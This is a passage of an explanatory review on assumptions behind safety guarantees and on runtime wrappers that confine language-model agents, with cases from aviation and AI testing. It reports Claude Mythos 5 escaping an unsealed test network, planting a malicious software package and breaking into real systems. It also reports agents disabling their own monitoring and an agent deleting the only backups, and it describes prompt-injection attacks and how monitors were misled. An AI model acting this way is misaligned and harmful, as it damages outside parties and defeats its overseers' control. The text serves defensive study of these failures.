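| How accurate the model is | 14.3% |
| Properties and structure of neural networks | about 4% |
| Environment, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, starting conditions, actuators and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27 percent of the guarantee labels. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists, even though perception errors such as a missed obstacle clearly threaten safety. Accurate sensing seems to be an unstated assumption in many analyses.

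Some papers state the assumption precisely. Li and colleagues cite a design by Yang and Ozay that is proven safe if at most a fixed number of measurements are missing from any series of a given length. An engineer can check such a condition against a real sensor's record.

Assumptions about neural networks were even rarer, although neural networks are common in these systems. Most papers treated the network as an ordinary mathematical function and stated no conditions specific to it. If such a system fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible, because nobody specified what the network had to do.

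The survey covers published research rather than engineering practice. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, and a broad label such as "how the model represents the system" may include some assumptions about sensing. Their search terms also probably favoured papers on modelling over papers on perception or deployed systems, and authors may omit assumptions to save space. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the size of the gap between modelling and perception.

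Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, delays and missed detections, and show how the guarantee changes as those limits loosen. The table of impact speeds does this for the brakes.

### Qantas flight 72: a protective system acts on false data

False sensor data can also make a protective system create danger. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers responded to false data by suddenly pushing the nose down. The aircraft had been on a safe path, and no learned component was involved.

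A wing loses lift when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, gets too large, so the computers lower the nose when this happens. Three separate units supply measurements of the angle. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one of the three began to send brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, two minutes before the aircraft pitched down. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

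The computers had a defence against a faulty unit. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either of these differed significantly from the other two readings, the computers ignored the current measurements and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This was very effective against a single spike, but it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers used a false angle.

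The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but the sudden movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport.

The defence relied on the assumption that a unit would not produce a series of spikes with that particular spacing. The unit probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. It marked its faulty attitude data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid, so it gave the computers no warning about them. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault.

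The unit's built-in tests did not check for this kind of error. The fault was still detectable on board, because the two healthy units repeatedly disagreed with the third for two minutes. A rule that stopped using a unit after repeated disagreements could have excluded the faulty one. The manufacturer later modified the unit to make detection more likely, and Airbus redesigned how the computers process the angles.

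Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Peer reviews, a formal safety assessment and simulations had all missed it, and the ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the sensor fault in 128 million hours of operation. Only one of the three affected an aircraft's path, and this family of aircraft had flown 28 million hours. That rate was within the limit that regulators accept for a failure of this severity, so the case is poor evidence that such protections do more harm than good. But it shows that a wrapper which can override the main controller needs protection against faults in its own sensors. The wrapper would have overridden a learned controller in the same way, even if that controller was flying well.

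### Tests that were not sealed off

A safety argument can also assume a barrier that doesn't exist. The AI company Anthropic tests how well its Claude language models can break into computers by having them search for secret information on a fictional company's network. The models run without the filters that normally block hacking, so the tests measure their full ability. The tests are safe only if the test network has no connection to the outside world.

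Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment describes four incidents in which that assumption was false. The instructions told each model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open, and the models broke into real systems. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

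Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the open connection. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. The review missed a fourth incident from January, which was not discovered until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

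In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic listed the checks that would have exposed the problem sooner: testing every route to the internet before the exercise, watching the logs during it, and reviewing the network records more thoroughly afterwards. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

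The false assumption did further damage because it was also in the models' instructions. Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet, but in its written reasoning it mostly explained them as parts of an elaborate simulation. When Anthropic showed the same computer outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. That instruction still applies if a configuration error makes the claim of no access false.

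Anthropic blames both the configuration and the models' behaviour. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. Both failures had to occur together, since a sealed network would have contained even a reckless model.

Any safety argument that relies on a monitor also depends on the assumption that the monitor is running. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened or removed safety monitoring during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If a monitor sends a message only when something goes wrong, engineers cannot tell from its silence whether all is well or someone has switched it off. They can tell if the monitor also sends a regular signal, and a separate program that the agent cannot change raises an alarm when the signal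 stops.

### Monitoring the assumptions

An *assumption monitor* checks during operation whether a condition in the safety argument still holds. For example, the Simplex monitor uses an assumed braking strength to check whether the car is too close to the obstacle, and an assumption monitor would check whether the brakes are that strong. The model monitor described earlier, which compares each movement with the model's predictions, is also an assumption monitor.

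Some assumptions are easy to monitor. If a proof allows at most two missing measurements in any ten, a program can count them. Other assumptions can be checked only through their effects. For example, a car can't directly measure how much braking the road allows, and gentle braking doesn't reveal it. If the driver or the controller commands braking of 3 m/s², the car slows at that rate both on a dry road and on a wet one that allows at most 5 m/s². The difference appears only when the command exceeds 5 m/s².

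As on the icy road in the earlier example, the car first brakes hard in its emergency stop, when braking can no longer prevent the collision. A brake test before the 43.2-metre point, like the one that distinguished a dry road from an icy one, would give the warning in time, but hard braking is unpleasant for the passengers.

A rain sensor gives an earlier and gentler warning, but it measures rain rather than grip. Relying on it means assuming that roads are slippery when it rains and not otherwise, so it would miss water from a burst pipe or a patch of oil on a sunny day.

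The same timing problem arises in software. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. Stopping the agent at that point does not undo the action.

Assumptions about data are harder to monitor. Li and colleagues give the example of monitors based on *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a record of past errors into an error bound for new data. The bound is reliable only if the new data come from the same distribution as the record. Such a monitor has the same weakness as the shield built on summer wind observations, and a change in the distribution is just as slow to detect.

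Learned components could help by reporting when they are outside their intended conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component output "unknown" or a warning of reduced quality when one of its assumptions fails, instead of an answer that may be wrong. The Qantas sensor unit had such a warning flag but did not set it for the false angles.

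Any monitor makes mistakes. Suppose one journey in 1,000 crosses a stretch of road that is too slippery for the model, and a monitor detects 95 percent of these stretches but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other journeys. The monitor then misses a slippery stretch on about one journey in 20,000, which is a large improvement over having no monitor. But it raises more than ten false alarms for every real one, and drivers may start to ignore the alarms. The 95 percent figure is also an assumption, since it comes from tests.

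A monitor can fail for the same reason as the system it checks. After the incidents, Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, on the records. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

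Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, though. In another of the incidents, the monitor would have raised an alarm only because the model had stated in its reasoning that it was causing harm, and the monitor flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, which it built to detect escapes from test environments, reliably catch all these behaviours. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic designed the monitors after it knew what had happened.

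Adding a monitor therefore replaces one assumption with another, which is worthwhile if the new one is easier to check or less likely to fail. Testing the internet connection before each exercise is easy, but it assumes the tester tries every route the model could find. Mythos 5 got out using login details it discovered during the exercise, so a test run only from its starting machine might have found nothing. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape before the exercise begins, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

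## How far can wrappers confine language-model agents?

Claude Mythos 5 was working as a *language-model agent* when it broke into real systems. Such an agent carries out tasks by writing text that other software acts on. It calls *tools*, functions such as "send e-mail" or "change booking", and may write commands or programs for a computer to run. Because it also reads text from strangers, it is exposed to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

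A wrapper can check each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, much as a shield checks commands to the water tank's valve. But engineers first have to decide what will replace the speeds, distances and braking manoeuvres in the earlier examples.

### State, model, fallback and undo

For an agent that handles customers' orders, most of the relevant state is in the company's database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that takes a snapshot of the database before each tool call and keeps its own journal of earlier calls. The wrapper never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so an injected note that the customer has already agreed has no effect. The journal needs this protection because rules about past events depend on records that an attacker may be able to write into (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

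The model has to describe what each action does. Engineers can write this down for a fixed list of tools, and Sankar and colleagues did so for 199. But a one-line command can start a script that opens hundreds of files and contacts another computer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore calls the action space open. Most wrappers for these agents check each action against rules about the present and the past, rather than calculating where it could eventually lead.

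The usual fallback is to refuse the action. A booking that stays as it was does no harm, whereas a drone without commands falls. Even so, what happens after a refusal affects how much work gets done. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, compared several responses on a set of simulated attacks, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
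|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that only receives a warning can still carry out the unsafe action. Blocking alone is safe but often leaves the agent unable to continue.

Whether an action can be undone depends on where its effects go, since a computer can discard a changed file but can't recall an e-mail that someone has read. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its outgoing network requests. It applies the file changes and sends the requests only if the observed effects comply with the rules.

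### An agent that may e-mail only addresses the user named

A wrapper can enforce this rule by collecting the addresses in the user's own messages and checking that every recipient, including anyone copied in, exactly matches one of them. An injected message cannot add an address to the list, however persuasive it is. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examined nine attack goals in a simulated bank and found that seven depended on whether the user had named the target.

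The rule is harder to apply if the user writes "Tell Bob the meeting is at three" and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, deals with such requests by dividing the agent in two. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a planning model receives the trusted request and writes a short program. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For Bob, the program has three steps:

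1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send the message to that address.

An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads the posts, but they can post a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a trusted interpreter that records where every value came from. The recipient in step 3 came from untrusted text, so the interpreter blocks the send.

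Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, finds the problem before any step runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine and marks the extracted address as untrusted. A *model checker*, which is a program that searches every path through such a machine, then tests the formula

AG(send message → recipient trusted)

AG means "on every path, at every step". The formula is false for this program, so the model checker returns a path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT passes that path to the planning model, which tries to write a better program. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies. Some of the others can't be fully checked in advance because they depend on facts known only when the program runs.

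Checking the whole program in advance can also verify some liveness properties, for example that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed to a human team. A monitor that can only halt a running program cannot enforce such properties. In a test with seven faulty plans, CaMeLoT rejected all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one, but Nikolaou and colleagues chose faults that CaMeL was not designed to detect. An accepted plan guarantees that the agent will call the tool, but not that the call will succeed.

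None of this checks what the message contains. If the user names a journalist's address, the agent can still write a password in the message. There is no exact test for whether a text discloses a secret, because an agent can paraphrase, translate or encode the secret.

If an agent has read a secret file, the wrapper can block all its later messages to outsiders, whatever they contain. A program can apply this rule exactly because it doesn't have to judge whether a message leaks the secret. However, the rule also blocks harmless messages, and it protects only secrets that someone has labelled.

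Otherwise, another language model has to read the text and judge it, and that judge is itself an unverified learned component. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) reports that its model-based guard identified 90.1 percent of rule violations and raised false alarms in 4.8 percent of harmless cases. If one message in 1,000 disclosed a secret, a judge with those rates would raise more than 50 false alarms for each disclosure it caught, which is the same problem the slippery-road monitor has. As with any fallible check, an agent that can reword a refused message gets more chances to get it through.

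### A proved gate for customer service

LEANGUARD has the most thoroughly proved decision step of these systems. Its engineers write three kinds of rule. A *permit* authorises a type of action, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* rules an action out. The wrapper allows a tool call exactly when

at least one permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no forbid applies ∧ no check produced an error

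The last condition means that a missing record leads to a refusal.

In one example, a customer asks to exchange an item, and an injected instruction tells the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. When the agent proposes the exchange, the wrapper checks the customer's account and its own journal. The gift card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange, so the wrapper refuses the call and returns the rules the call broke. The agent then asks the customer and proposes a corrected exchange. Once the customer confirms, the wrapper allows the call and records it before the tool runs. The confirmation covers only that exact exchange and works only once.

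Sankar and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the wrapper allows only calls that satisfy the formal meaning of the rules. The proof assumes that the snapshot matches the database and that every call passes through the wrapper. It doesn't cover the step that turns free conversation into a record of consent.

The engineers tested the wrapper on τ²-bench, where an agent must follow a written policy while handling simulated customers' requests to a shop, an airline or a telephone company. They turned the enforceable parts of the three policies into 45 rules. Without the wrapper, five models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 conversations, and with it they carried out none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the wrapper gave no reasons for refusals, and to 70.9 percent when it did. The second drop could be due to chance.

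A second benchmark, DTap, tests the agent with malicious requests and prompt injections. The wrapper cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In this test, the agent could read records but not change anything, so much of the protection came from blocking actions that legitimate tasks also needed. The telephone company's tasks rarely needed changes. The agent completed about 75 percent of them with or without the wrapper, while attack success fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. This result is better evidence that a wrapper can stop attacks without blocking much legitimate work.

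The wrapper cannot stop attacks in which the harm is in the agent's reply to the user. Such attacks succeeded in 30.2 percent of the customer-service and travel cases with the wrapper and 41.0 percent without it.

### Running a command before deciding on it

A coding agent needs a different design because its commands have no fixed list of effects. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload harmless status reports, but must not upload the inventory. The agent runs three commands:

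1. Upload the file "report".
2. Copy the inventory into "report".
3. Upload "report" again.

The first and third commands are identical, so no check of the command's text can tell them apart. Tether gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive". It traces the requests each command makes to the operating system to work out which files the command read and wrote. After the second command, it changes the label of "report" to "sensitive", so it allows the upload in the first command and refuses it in the third.

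Tether also keeps a label for the agent's own working memory. When the agent reads a file, the rule is

new memory label = the stricter of the old memory label and the file's label

Anything the agent later writes from memory receives at least this label. As a deliberate precaution, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first, even if it doesn't.

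Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their 24-rule policy for action sequences of any length. One is that, if the agent starts without secret data, no permitted sequence of actions brings secret data into its memory. The proofs apply to Tether's simplified description of actions. The researchers could only test whether Tether translates real commands into that description correctly.

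The comparison of Tether with Auto Mode used replays of recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks. Auto Mode is a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. The table combines the results from both benchmarks.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
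| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The language model applied the same written policy inconsistently and missed attacks hidden inside scripts. But the comparison favours Tether, because the researchers included only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so new tasks might trigger more false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other can be judged only by reading the content. For example, an agent may insert a harmful change into a program it has permission to edit, which no rule about where information flows prevents. The tracing also slowed the experiments considerably, and a practical version would need a faster method.

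### Turning a written policy into rules

All these wrappers depend on having the right rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language that makes rules easy to write. A rule for bank transfers has three parts:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user for approval.

A wrapper can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider, which returns the decision to the unverified component.

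In tests with a simulated household robot, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous task, and completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But the researchers wrote those rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, so the test is weak evidence of how well they handle hazards nobody has listed. When a language model wrote the rules from examples, they caught 87.3 percent of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

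Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model translates a company's policy into rules. The policy clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked all tools, including those that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. Other rules required information that a tool doesn't receive. Simple checks against the list of tools repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the retail rules for such defects. After all the filtering, only 10 of 79 airline rules and 5 of 53 retail rules remained.

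On τ²-bench, those few rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop, without reducing task success. Each decision takes microseconds and needs no language model. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a wrapper that calls a language model to check every change, the simulations took 74 percent longer.

They also tested the bank in AgentDojo, a benchmark that adds prompt injections to ordinary office and banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 46.5 percent of cases without a wrapper and in none with it, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. In one failed task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the wrapper refused because it allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, and this account number appeared only in the bill. The rule blocks even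 legitimate payments of this kind because an attacker could have written the bill. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the agent diverted an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows.

CaMeL similarly lowers task completion. Yu and colleagues report a drop of 3 to 32 percentage points in its original evaluation, depending on the model, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. But better planning cannot recover every lost task. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test without attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of 97 legitimate tasks because the plans broke the security rules.

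### What the word "verified" covers

LEANGUARD's central proof is about its *rule engine*, the program that applies the rules. If an engineer forgets to require confirmation for refunds, the engine will correctly apply a policy that allows unconfirmed refunds. Tether's seven proofs also show that a particular set of rules has certain consequences.

In VeriGuard, a language model turns a plain-language request into a short policy program and a list of conditions the program must meet. A verification tool then proves that the program meets them. When the agent runs, another call to a language model reads the agent's output and fills in the program's inputs.

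For the e-mail rule, the program might be proven to return "deny" for every address outside the list. But if the agent is about to write to an attacker and the model mistakenly gives the program Bob's address, the program correctly approves that address and the message goes to the attacker. The proof covers the program but not the model that supplies its inputs. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a person has to check whether the conditions match what the user meant.

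VeriGuard stopped every attack in the main experiment, but so did a simpler guard in which a language model judged each action directly. VeriGuard's advantage was in task completion, which with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 63.3 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for the simpler guard. The attack rate had already reached zero before the verification step was added, so the experiment doesn't show how much verification contributed to security.

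ShieldAgent's safety claim is statistical. The system uses a language model to extract logical rules from policy documents and gives each rule a weight learned from data. It estimates how likely the situation is to be safe with and without the proposed action, and blocks the action if it lowers that estimate too far. The logic makes the decision easier to explain, but the 90.1 percent figure describes performance on a benchmark and could change with a new type of attack or a different agent.

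### Simplex for infrastructure and mission operations

Some proposals apply the layout of a Simplex system to decisions much larger than a motor command. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) consider agents that manage cloud systems. In their example, an agent that needs disk space finds a backup folder named "active". It takes the name to mean that backups are in progress and deletes the contents, the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent had permission to delete files, and the command broke no formal rule.

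He and Yu therefore require agents to submit a proposed change with the evidence for it. A panel of language models from different families, with roles such as security auditor and database administrator, votes on the proposal. Riskier changes need stronger agreement. A trusted gate makes the change only after checking the votes and their digital signatures. If the panel refuses, the system stays as it is.

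On test cases drawn from 500 simulated changes, the panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe proposals, compared with 18.5 percent for a single model. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. The safety figures leave out ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest to judge. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so He and Yu use past decisions to estimate how correlated the models' errors are. The gate can guarantee that the panel voted, but not that it was right, whereas in Simplex engineers verify the switching rule itself.

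*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company MSBAI for work such as tracking satellites and designing aircraft. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks each one against hard limits, and an established physics program, rather than a language model, makes the final decision. For example, a learned model may flag two satellites as likely to collide, but a conventional orbit calculation has to confirm it.

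The strongest results concern usefulness, not accidents prevented. In one application, the share of airflow simulations that ran successfully on new aircraft shapes rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. The approach also needs a trusted calculation to consult, which physics provides for satellites, but nothing comparable exists for the effects of an e-mail.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

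*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the small water-tank example, the abstraction serves as the world model, the temporal-logic formula as the specification, and the safety game as the verifier.

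The first argument for the proposal is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations someone tried, and a capable system might behave differently in others. An untrusted AI system can also do the laborious work of finding the proof, as Claude Code did for the drone, while a small, trusted program checks it. Sistla and colleagues take the same approach, using a language model to search for either a proof that their policy is safe or a sequence of actions that breaks it.

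Critics object that the world model and the specification are the hard parts. To prove an e-mail harmless, the model would have to predict what its readers will do, and the specification would have to define harm. If either is wrong, an e-mail can still be harmful despite a valid proof. The deleted backups show that this can happen even inside a company's own computers, because the harm depended on what a folder's name meant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that the link between observations and a model's symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty.

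The proponents reply that a world model can be useful without making exact predictions. If it gives ranges of outcomes, the verifier can still put an upper limit on the probability of harm. The specification can also rule out particular disasters without capturing everything people value. Engineers took the same approach when they assumed weak brakes for a wet road.

This answers the objection when cautious assumptions still leave the system something useful to do. A car can still drive if its model assumes weak brakes. But if the model allows for every possible reaction to an e-mail, the verifier can approve almost no e-mails. The dispute is therefore about how many valuable tasks people can separate from the open world well enough to model them cautiously.

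By late 2026, working systems had achieved this only for narrow tasks. LEANGUARD's specification covers operations on a database, and Tether's covers the movement of labelled information, so neither needs a model of human reactions. GURU's developers plan to extend their approach to a small nuclear reactor, where the world model comes from physics. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still lists writing specifications and keeping models faithful to reality as research problems for machines that use large learned models in open settings.
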